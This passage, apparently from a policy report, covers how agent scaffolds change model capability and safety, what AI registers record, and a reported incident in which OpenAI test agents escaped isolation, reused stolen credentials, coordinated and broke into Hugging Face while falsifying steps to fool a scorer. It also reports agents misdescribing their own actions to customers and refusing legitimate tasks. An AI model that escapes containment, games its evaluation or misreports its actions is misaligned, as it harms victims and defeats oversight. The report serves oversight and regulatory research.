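The survey also reports that scaffolds made less difference to newer models on this test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. That could mean that good models depend less on their scaffolds, or that the remaining tasks are hard for every agent. The 27-point drop for Claude Opus 5, a newer model on a harder test, makes the second explanation more likely.

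### Consequences for a compute threshold

These results only indirectly support using compute to decide which developers to examine first, because none of the experiments varied training compute alone. The "model" in Bulut's 81% figure includes training data, design and fine-tuning, so the figure doesn't mean that training compute explains 81% of ability.

No single compute threshold can correct for a scaffold that helps one model and hinders another. If better scaffolds raised every model's capability equally, the problem would be easier, because lawmakers could lower the threshold to compensate. With a compute-equivalent gain of 5, they could move it from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to keep lowering it as scaffolds improved, though, and each change would bring in many more developers.

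Test scores have a different weakness, because a provider that wants to show its model is below the frontier has a reason to test it with a mediocre scaffold. The EU's Code of Practice rules this out only for companies that sign it. The highest score from several good scaffolds is a better guide to danger than the average, since an attacker will use whichever works best. Testing several scaffolds needn't be expensive, at least on ordinary coding tasks. The final runs of Zhang and colleagues' whole grid cost about $216.

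Later scaffolds may exceed even the highest score, so Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with protective measures starting before capability reaches a dangerous level.

No authority could test every model with every scaffold, but it might be able to estimate some of the missing results. When Bulut had data on a model and a scaffold separately, the predicted success rate for the untested pair was off by 4 to 7 points on average. With data on only one of them, the error was about 11 points. A private scaffold like the invoice firm's would fall into the second case, however thoroughly the laboratory had tested its model. Bulut advises users to test a model in the scaffold they intend to deploy.

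## Experiments on safety: same model, different scaffold

Developers usually test a model's safety by sending it questions directly and scoring the answers. An agent built on the model gets different input and can do more than answer, so a good score may not apply to the agent. In experiments published in 2026, changing the scaffold usually had little effect on average but sometimes had a large effect on an individual model. Because a firm's agent usually depends on one model, a small average effect doesn't rule out a large effect on that agent.

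Safety here means what a model tends to do, such as refusing a harmful request or following a rule, whereas the capability experiments measured what it can do.

### The case against questionnaires

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation to a model and ask how it would act. In one of their examples, the model is a babysitter and can either keep the child safe or expose it to something lethal. Using such answers to judge an agent assumes what they call "scaffold-generalization", meaning that a model's answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold. They give four reasons for doubt:

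- **Input:** A questionnaire states the morally relevant facts in a few sentences. An agent has to find them among emails, files and chat messages.
- **Output:** A questionnaire often offers a few fixed answers. An agent combines many small actions, each of which may look harmless.
- **Interaction:** A questionnaire usually ends after one reply, while an agent continues for many steps and reacts to the results.
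- **Processing:** A scaffold adds planning steps and memory.

The invoice agent shows why the input matters. If asked, nearly any current model would presumably say it wouldn't pay a forged invoice, but the agent receives an invoice that nobody has labelled as forged.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue only that testers need evidence before assuming that results from chatbots carry over to agents. They do cite some evidence that results don't carry over, including work by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. But they call the evidence preliminary and the question open, and they accept that good questionnaires may be valid for chatbots. For agents, they want proof that a test works. A tester could, for example, check whether it catches a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

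### Small average effects

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much a scaffold changes a model's answers. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4, took four benchmarks. These covered social bias, common falsehoods, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

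- a *ReAct* loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools
- a *multi-agent* scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first may revise it
- a *map-reduce* scaffold, which splits the question into parts, has the model answer each separately and combines the results

Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis in advance and scored 60,112 answers. The models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when asked directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold stayed within the 2-point margin that Gringras had decided beforehand to treat as negligible. Map-reduce lowered the rate by 7.3 points, which is about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

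Scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variance in the results, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. That makes scaffolds sound almost irrelevant, but a rough calculation shows how little the figure reveals. Each answer counts as 1 if safe and 0 if unsafe. With about 73.7% of answers safe overall, the total variance is:

0.737 × (1 − 0.737) ≈ 0.194

The four rates differ from their mean by about 2.3, 1.5, 1.4 and 5.1 percentage points, which gives a variance between scaffolds of about 0.00086:

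0.00086 ÷ 0.194 ≈ 0.4%

This is close to Gringras's figure. Individual answers vary so much for other reasons that even a scaffold that spoils one in 14 adds little to the total variation. The 0.5% is therefore not comparable with the scaffold's 8% or 88% share in the capability experiments, which divided up the differences between average scores.

### Large effects on single models

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy benchmark, five models resisted the user's opinion at these rates:

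| Model | Direct (%) | Map-reduce (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

Scores moved up or down by about 9 points on average, but the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Opus and Llama 4 moved 35.6 points apart. A firm that ran Opus in this scaffold and relied on the overall figure would expect a tiny improvement but get a much more sycophantic agent. The largest gap between any model's best and worst scaffolds was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek on the benchmark of common falsehoods.

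The wording of a scaffold's instructions can matter as much as its structure. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the same chain of four model calls and varied only how insistently the prompts told the model to check for bias. No model's score on the bias benchmark changed by more than 4 points with mild instructions, but Mistral's fell by 22 with aggressive ones. Models increasingly answered that a question could not be settled even when the passage contained the answer. A register that listed only "four-step review" would not distinguish these scaffolds.

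### The part played by question format

Some of the map-reduce result comes from the question format. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. In a sample of traced runs, Gringras found signs of options in half of the inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the steps that answered the parts. The final step received the options again, but it had to match them to answers written without them.

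Gringras then included the answer options in every step and tested five models on 200 questions about bias and common falsehoods. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost. Llama 4 recovered nothing, so missing options can't be the whole explanation.

Format also changed the scores when Gringras gave models the whole question. When matched questions went from multiple-choice to open-ended, the bias score rose from 94.3% to 99.2% and resistance to sycophancy rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring.

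The map-reduce result is still a warning for builders, because a scaffold that loses answer options could also lose an instruction to ask before paying. Gringras found that the map-reduce scaffold did pass on the general instructions, and recommends that auditors trace what reaches each step.

A bigger limitation is that the models mostly answered questions. The ReAct loop offered only a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. The results are good evidence about answers produced inside a scaffold, but weak evidence about agents that send emails or money. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus from the analysis reduces the map-reduce effect from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

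### Rule-breaking in a simulated bank

Huyut tested the actions of agents built from four open-weight models, which served customers of a simulated bank. The bank's manual paraphrased EU rules on matters such as loans, payments and money laundering. Each model handled 156 cases with each of five scaffolds, for a total of 3,120 episodes. A program scored the actions that the agent executed and the messages it sent. An episode counted as correct if the agent broke no rules and did everything required.

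| Correct episodes (%) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8 Flash Next | Gemma 4 31B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lookups, then one decision | 88.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 93.6 | 90.5 |
| Tool loop with the full manual | 84.6 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 88.8 |
| Tool loop, manual available only by search | 89.7 | 87.8 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 87.3 |
| Tool loop with a long customer history | 85.9 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
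| Tool loop with a reviewer | 92.9 | 89.7 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 92.1 |
| Range across scaffolds (points) | 8.3 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

Qwen was the best of the four models with the reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the manual. A bank that compared models in only one scaffold could easily pick the wrong model. For DeepSeek V4.1, the scaffold made no detectable difference.

Huyut also tested whether the scaffold's effect differs between models. The result was inconclusive (p = 0.07). If scaffolds affected all models equally, differences this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Gringras's much larger dataset leaves practically no doubt that such differences exist, at least for answers to questions, so they probably exist here too.

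The reviewer was a second copy of the same model, and it approved or blocked each message and each action that would change something. It cut rule violations from 9.6% of episodes to 6.4%. Huyut had expected it to make the agent refuse more legitimate requests, but it didn't. It did increase the amount of text the model had to process to about 1.8 times as much. It didn't help with the 14-day limit for withdrawing from a loan, where agents got 66.7% of cases right with or without it. The reviewer presumably made the same mistakes with dates as the agent, and Huyut recommends using ordinary code for such rules.

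Adding 80 harmless entries of customer history raised the violation rate from 9.6% to 11.1%, a small effect but probably not chance (p = 0.02). Huyut cites Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who found more violations as harmless memories accumulated, but also Sun and colleagues, who found agents safer after a series of harmless tasks. Huyut's agents didn't write the history themselves, so the experiment doesn't test the danger that an agent stores a false account number and uses it later.

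All four models were of moderate size and ran with reasoning mode turned off. Stronger models might handle dates better, which could shrink or widen the differences between scaffolds.

### Fewer violations because less gets done

In *SABER*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 716 tasks in isolated software projects that contained traps. Some files hid malicious instructions, some tasks had a dangerous shortcut, and some projects contained warnings that the agent needed to notice. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did something harmful in 54.7% of the runs included in the results. On HarmBench, an older test of harmful requests, the same model's unsafe rate was 0.6%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about inferring safe actions from safe answers.

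Hu and colleagues then repeated 100 of the tasks with three scaffolds: their own ReAct loop and two public ones, LangGraph and Pi. The average violation rates were 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%, and the models' rankings remained similar. Huyut describes this as a null result. But the rates leave out runs in which the agent failed or refused unnecessarily, and those became about twice as common with the public scaffolds. Counting every run changes the picture:

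| Average over 13 models (%) | ReAct loop | LangGraph | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 26.2 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| Failed or refused unnecessarily | 11.3 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Harmful (the remainder) | 62.5 | 52.4 | 53.1 |

Agents in the public scaffolds did something harmful in about 10 fewer tasks per 100, almost entirely because they got less done. Hu and colleagues reasonably exclude failed runs, because otherwise a useless model would look safe. But a firm choosing a scaffold needs both the harm rate across all runs and the rate among successful ones.

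Individual models' violation rates again changed much more than the average. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 60.7% in the ReAct loop to 39.2% in Pi. Across the 100 tasks, its harmful runs fell from 54 to 29, safe runs rose from 35 to 45, and failures rose from 11 to 26, so it became both safer and less capable. DeepSeek-R1's rate hardly changed, from 79.2% to 80.0%, but its harmful runs fell from 76 to 40 because it failed half of the tasks. With only 100 tasks per model, chance could easily shift a single rate by 10 points, but probably not by GPT-5.4's 21.5 points.

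One task suggests how much the available tools matter. The agent had to clear one project's old files, using either a tool that moved only that project's files into quarantine or one that deleted a store shared by several projects. Opus chose the quarantine tool and DeepSeek-R1 chose the deletion tool. DeepSeek-R1 couldn't have made that mistake so easily without the deletion tool.

None of the three experiments varied permissions, for instance by testing the same agent with payment limits of €1,000 and €50,000, so they don't measure the effect of a higher limit. Huyut's reviewer was the closest to a permission control because it could block an action, but it was a fallible model rather than a fixed limit.

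### What a transcript leaves out

Many companies check customer service by reading a sample of conversations. Huyut estimated how many violations such a check would miss. In 26% of the 287 episodes with a violation, the agent told the customer it had not done what it had just done. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the deadline and then wrote that it couldn't cancel because the deadline had passed, so someone reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

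This happened most often with the scaffold that asked for a single decision, in 41% of its violations. With that scaffold, the model wrote its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several episodes, it noticed its date mistake while writing the message, after it had already listed the cancellation.

The 26% is approximate because two language models labelled the episodes, although Huyut checked 100 by hand and mostly agreed with the labels. The customer's second message also followed a script that assumed a refusal, which may have encouraged the agent to claim one.

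A final message can also mislead when an agent refuses only after doing harm. Hu and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.4 executed a script that deleted two database tables, then inspected the script and stopped because of the risk. Such late refusals made up 7.4% of GPT-5.4's harmful runs and 9.0% of Opus's, and somebody who read only the last message might mistake them for caution. An automatic judge made the opposite error when it marked one agent's run as harmful because the agent had quoted a dangerous command that it never ran.

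Anyone checking an agent therefore needs a log of its actions as well as its messages. The invoice agent might tell a supplier that a payment is on hold when the bank has already sent it. The EU's Code of Practice calls for random samples of inputs and outputs, which would expose this only if they included tool calls.

### Testing 40,960 configurations

If each model can behave differently in each scaffold, the safest policy would be to test every configuration. Suppose a firm can choose among 5 models and 4 scaffolds, switch 10 tools on or off separately, and run the agent with or without memory:

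5 × 4 × 2¹⁰ × 2 = 40,960

Adding three possible payment limits would triple the number of configurations from 40,960 to 122,880. Even without them, running Huyut's 156 cases once on each configuration would take about 6.4 million episodes. At about 12 cents per run, the cost in Zhang and colleagues' coding experiment, that would come to roughly $770,000, and the tests would have to be repeated whenever the models changed. They would also often miss rare faults. An agent that breaks a rule once in 1,000 tasks has an 86% chance of completing 156 cases without a violation.

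Software testers commonly reduce such numbers with pairwise testing, in which they choose configurations so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. Here that takes only 20 configurations. But some failures occur only when three settings are combined. For example, a forged invoice might arrive through the email tool, leave a false account number in memory and cause the payment tool to send money to that account. Covering every combination of three settings would take more than 40 configurations, which is still practical.

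Testers could also group the tools by the worst thing each can do. With three groups (tools that only read, tools that change the firm's own records, and tools that send money or data outside), the total falls to 5 × 4 × 2³ × 2 = 320. Grouping by purpose would be riskier, because both tools in Hu and colleagues' file-clearing task serve the same purpose.

A firm that has already chosen its configuration needs far fewer tests, because it can test just that one and the 18 that differ from it by a single model, scaffold, tool or memory setting. A laboratory can't run these tests for its customers unless it knows what they have built.

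Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest concentrating on situations that would reveal most about a specific threat, rather than covering every scaffold. For the invoice agent, that could mean a convincing forgery followed by pressure to pay at once. Gringras recommends testing any model meant for agents both directly and in at least one scaffold that splits up its tasks. This would catch some bad combinations of model and scaffold, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves in a customer's own scaffold.

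A payment limit that the scaffold's code enforces needs little of this testing because it works the same way whichever model requests the payment. The firm can check it once for each of the four scaffolds. The check is valid only if all payments pass through that code, and an agent that can also operate a web browser might pay through the bank's website instead.

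## What registers and surveys of deployed agents record

Regulators and others who want to test an agent's configuration must first know what it is, but existing registers and surveys contain little of this information. China has published more than 2,000 register entries, but they have no fields for tools or permissions. The EU does not appear to have published its list of the riskiest models, and California has no central list. The most detailed public source on agents is an academic survey of 30 products.

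### China's totals

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announces new totals about every two months. Its latest announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), covers the period to 31 October. Earlier official figures appear in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The totals for 2024 and April 2026 can be calculated from the number of new entries.

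| Date | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations, which cover products that put new software around a model officials have already tested, more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, while filings grew by two-thirds. Some of the registered products are probably agents. The regulator doesn't count agents separately, though its latest announcement gives separate figures for services that run on phones (three new ones) and for humanlike companions (one).

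The totals are also cumulative. Throughout 2026, each equals the previous total plus the new entries that Digital Policy Alert, Yicai and the regulator report, with nothing subtracted. The total of 1,245 therefore presumably counts every service that has ever completed filing, including those that have closed, so the number still running may be lower.

Local offices keep their own lists of registered applications. Shanghai's list had 211 entries in early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026). That was more than a quarter of the national total that month.

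### What a Chinese entry contains

For Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analyst collected the 3,739 public records up to April 2025. Most are algorithm filings under the deep synthesis rules, and the regulator's totals above exclude these filings. Each record gives a number, an approval date, and the product's name, owner and province. Some also give a very brief description, whether the product is for businesses or consumers, and the app or website where consumers can find it.

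An entry for the Shanghai firm's invoice agent might therefore consist of a product name, a company name, a city, a date and a number. The regulator also requires live applications to display the name of the model they use and its filing or launch number, so a customer could see which model the agent runs on. Neither the entry nor the display would show that the agent can make payments. Officials have more information in the filing papers but don't publish them.

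In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records, updated to November 2025, building partly on Trivium's work. Qian combined two datasets. One covers public generative AI services, including models that companies trained or fine-tuned and applications that use someone else's model unchanged. The other covers individual algorithms that generate text, images, audio or video, and Qian used it mainly to study the leading developers. Qian warns that the data are not perfectly clean and may have gaps.

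Later versions of a model mostly don't appear separately in the register. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share one entry, and Alibaba's many Qwen models are listed under a single name. Qian found that only a few developers had refiled after updating a model, all in 2022 and 2023. The regulator reported only one amended filing in September and October 2026, which suggests that this hasn't changed much. Companies sometimes file to cover a new kind of device. In November, Yicai reported that Apple had completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops.

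An entry that lists only "Claude", without the version, could refer to models that differ greatly. In the coding tests described earlier, a later Claude model solved 24 percentage points more tasks than an earlier one in the same simple scaffold.

The records also omit everything exempt from filing, such as companies' internal tools and military research. Qian notes that this makes AI for businesses look rarer than it is. Entries typically appear two to five months after the developer applies, so the register is always somewhat out of date.

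### Three agents among the state's deployments

Among deployments by organisations with links to the state, Qian found only three entries that resembled agents: one from the IT group Inspur, an assistant for the World AI Conference, and one from the carmaker Great Wall Motors, in which the state holds about 8%. This count does not cover the whole register. In Trivium's earlier dataset, organisations with links to the state owned only about 22% of the records.

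The three entries are weak evidence even about state-linked organisations, because the descriptions are so short. Qian also counted seven customer service assistants at state-controlled banks and five medical assistants at public hospitals. A bank's assistant could have the same entry whether it only answers questions or also refunds fees and blocks cards.

### Paying companies to file

Dozens of cities pay companies between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for each filing they complete. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) in 2025, which is 50 times the maximum fine of 100,000 yuan for ignoring the rules.

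Rewards of this size probably make the register more complete, because they give companies that are unsure whether they need to file a good reason to do so. They also make the totals less useful as a measure of AI development. Local officials often cite the number of filed models as evidence of innovation, but Qian suspects that some entries exist mainly because a city was paying for them. The number of entries is also a poor measure of a company's technical strength. In Trivium's data, Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 records and DeepSeek had three.

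### What the EU and California have published

The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the Commission did not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Providers have had to notify the Commission of such models since August 2025. The Commission confirms that its AI Office has since received information from providers and discussed compliance with them.

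The Commission has also been reluctant to release more basic information. In September it would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen didn't name the companies that received the first formal requests for information.

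One possible reason for the delay is a lack of detailed criteria. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, cites an internal document in which the Commission gave low priority to rules on designating models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Commission could start with the models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

The set of training-content summaries that providers must publish is incomplete too. Bertuzzi (2026) reports that in March an official said larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including these summaries. When enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab had assessed 39 summaries, and 20 were still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab points out that this might be lawful if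 Sol is built on Luna, but an outsider can't easily check whether it is. Even a complete set would describe only training data, so it would be of little use to someone investigating an agent.

The EU's database of high-risk systems would be more relevant, but it will presumably stay empty until the high-risk rules begin to apply in December 2027. National supervision has also been slow to start. Yicai, citing a European Parliament briefing, reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

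In California, developers publish their SB 53 frameworks and reports on their own websites, so anyone who wants an overview has to collect them company by company. The law exempts summaries of internal-use risks from public records requests.

### The AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates, then checked them against three sets of criteria:

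- **Agency:** The agent must work with limited supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the chat and adapt to new tasks.
- **Impact:** It must attract many web searches or GitHub stars, or come from a company that is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to certain industry safety initiatives.
- **Practicality:** It must be publicly available, usable without programming and suitable for general work.

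The invoice agent would not qualify, because it does only one kind of work. Agents that companies built for internal use don't qualify either.

Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each agent from public documents, and a second person checked every entry. They did not test the agents. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

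The fields cover far more of an agent than China's public records do:

| | Chinese public records | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Base model | Name, displayed in the product | Yes, if disclosed |
| Tools | No | Yes, if disclosed |
| Memory | No | Yes, if disclosed |
| Approval requirements | No | As documented by the developer |
| Safety tests | No | Yes, if disclosed |
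| Settings each customer uses | No | No |

The last row limits what the Index can show about permissions. For products that let customers build their own agents, the Index describes the most capable version a customer could easily set up. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but customers can change this, and agents that start automatically can run without approval. The Index can therefore record that a payment limit is adjustable, but not that one customer has raised it to €50,000.

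### Safety tests of the model and of the agent

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%, compared with about 8% of all other fields. Products for building business agents had the most gaps in safety information, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests.

Most of the tests that developers published were of the underlying model. Only four agents (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had their own system card, a document that describes a system and its safety tests. A case study in the same paper counts two, so the number depends on what qualifies. A buyer of most of these agents would have to infer the agent's safety from tests of its model, which the experiments on scaffolds suggest can be unreliable.

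A missing disclosure doesn't prove that a developer skipped the test. Of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, only one had a published safety framework, but Chinese providers may have described their safeguards in filings that officials keep confidential. The Index is also weighted towards large, well-known companies. Smaller developers may well disclose less, although Staufer and colleagues say only that the pattern could differ.

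### Many agents, few models

Nearly all the agents in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The main exceptions are agents from Chinese developers, which run their own models. This is good evidence that model registries are useful, because officials who examined three companies' models would have examined part of almost every agent in the Index. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluators could concentrate on a handful of models, but also warn that a fault or price change at one developer could affect many products at once.

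China's register makes this kind of dependence harder to see. In Trivium's data, 971 products had "large model" in their names, and the analyst suspected that most were lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama. Each has its own entry, but the listed fields don't include the original model.

Even a register that named the model would go out of date quickly for some products. Nine of the 30 agents let users choose among models from different companies, so two customers of the same product could run agents with quite different abilities.

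A register entry is also of limited use if people can't match it to an agent they encounter. Only seven of the 30 developers publish stable technical details that let a website recognise their agent, and six agents are set up to look like an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify where a request came from. Even with a complete register, a supplier whose online portal received a strange request from another agent might not be able to tell which product sent it.

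### How many agents are in use?

Estimates of the total are much rougher, partly because they count different things. Staufer and colleagues mention AIAgentsList.com, a directory of more than 600 products described as agentic, and a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. Neither a count of products nor a count of companies shows how many agents are running or what they can do. Both sources are also old for this market and predate the spread of OpenClaw, which people can run without telling anyone.

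Chinese registration data are more recent but can't fill this gap, because they don't identify agents and they leave out internal ones. None of these sources would include an office agent that pays its own company's bills, like the original invoice agent.

### Whether registration reduces harm

None of these registers or surveys can show whether registration has made AI safer. China's announcements list only services that completed the procedure, so outsiders can't tell how many services officials rejected or how many developers had to change a model before it passed. The rising totals could reflect more products, stricter enforcement or bigger subsidies.

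A researcher could use the numbers displayed in Chinese products to compare complaints about filed services with complaints about registered applications, which go through a lighter procedure. But the two groups also differ in other ways. Filed services include the most popular chatbots, which would attract more complaints even if they were safer. Correcting for this would require user counts, which the public records don't include.

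Researchers could more easily study a law's effect on disclosure. SB 53 took effect the day after the Index's cut-off date, so a new edition could show whether more developers now publish safety tests of their agents. Developers outside the law's scope could be a rough comparison group, although the largest laboratories already disclosed more than the others before it applied. To find out whether agents had also caused less damage, researchers would need records of what went wrong and which configuration was running at the time.

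## Incidents involving agents and who had to report them

Three cases from 2026 show how agents caused trouble and how officials found out. In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Earlier in the year, Chinese authorities had begun warning about the open-source agent OpenClaw.

In both cases, OpenAI was running the agents internally, and in the July case they ran mostly on a model it never meant to release. Officials would have learned little about them from a register of released models. Few laws clearly required OpenAI to report either case, and the Australian government learned of its breach from an email almost three months later.

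Three cases can't show how common such incidents are. They are known because a company or an agency disclosed them, and much of the evidence on the first two comes from OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which agents try to exploit security flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. Some agents escaped onto the internet, used other people's login credentials, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

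OpenAI described the incident in a technical report of 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an outside investigation, appeared the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,300 agents. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They were not paid, but OpenAI could redact non-public information and set the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards. Because there was so much material, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read much of it.

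### Which part of the agents mattered

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. This split may reflect how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so it doesn't by itself show that the research model was more prone to attack. But OpenAI had trained the research model to be unusually persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and found that training had sometimes rewarded it for reaching beyond its assigned tools. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, so a compute threshold would probably have covered both or neither.

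**Scaffold.** After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents taking the same test compromised systems that were off limits. In preliminary experiments, the scaffold and standing instructions of Codex, its coding product, cut the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the lighter instructions OpenAI uses for research. The effect was much larger than any in the safety experiments described earlier. However, this is OpenAI's own result, published when the company had a strong incentive to show that its products were safer than its tests. OpenAI also changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so the figure doesn't separate their effects.

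The agents shared a service for installing software packages, and they used it to reach each other and the internet. An entry for "package installation" in a register of tools would have looked harmless.

About 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues think they achieved things together that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. Tests that run one agent at a time would not detect this kind of group behavior.

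OpenAI had given the agents narrow permissions, but they then obtained access that nobody had granted. An accurate record of the permissions OpenAI granted would have greatly understated what the agents could do.

The tasks mattered too, although no register has a field for them. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one of the other 700:

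(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47 times

The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, because many already believed that their task was impossible.

### Who knew, and when

OpenAI's own chronology includes several early warnings:

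| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but they advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the package service and shut it down |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with new restrictions |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
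| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role |

OpenAI acted within a day of making the connection, but a week after the attack ended. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI discovered the activity well after somebody had alerted the FBI.

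California's SB 53 was the only state frontier law in force, but its duty to report a loss of control didn't apply because nobody was hurt. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that state senator Scott Wiener considers the law's narrowness a mistake. The clause on deceptive models might have applied, because at least 96 of the agents' records contained falsified steps. But Wijk and colleagues found that the falsified steps were aimed at the automatic scorer, not people, and the clause also depends on catastrophic risk. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

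The victim may have had clearer reporting duties than the company whose agents attacked it. European data protection law, for example, generally requires an organisation to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement.

A model register would have added almost no useful information. Neither the 2024 registry proposal nor China's filing system would have included an unreleased research model. An entry for GPT-5.6 Sol would have identified OpenAI as its developer, but Hugging Face didn't know that OpenAI's models were involved. The companies made the connection because they found the same stolen credentials and the name of an OpenAI server in their investigations.

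SB 53's summaries of risks from internal use come closer to what officials needed, but a quarterly summary could easily miss a test that went wrong in five days. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. A register could help establish only which models were involved.

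### The Medicare portal

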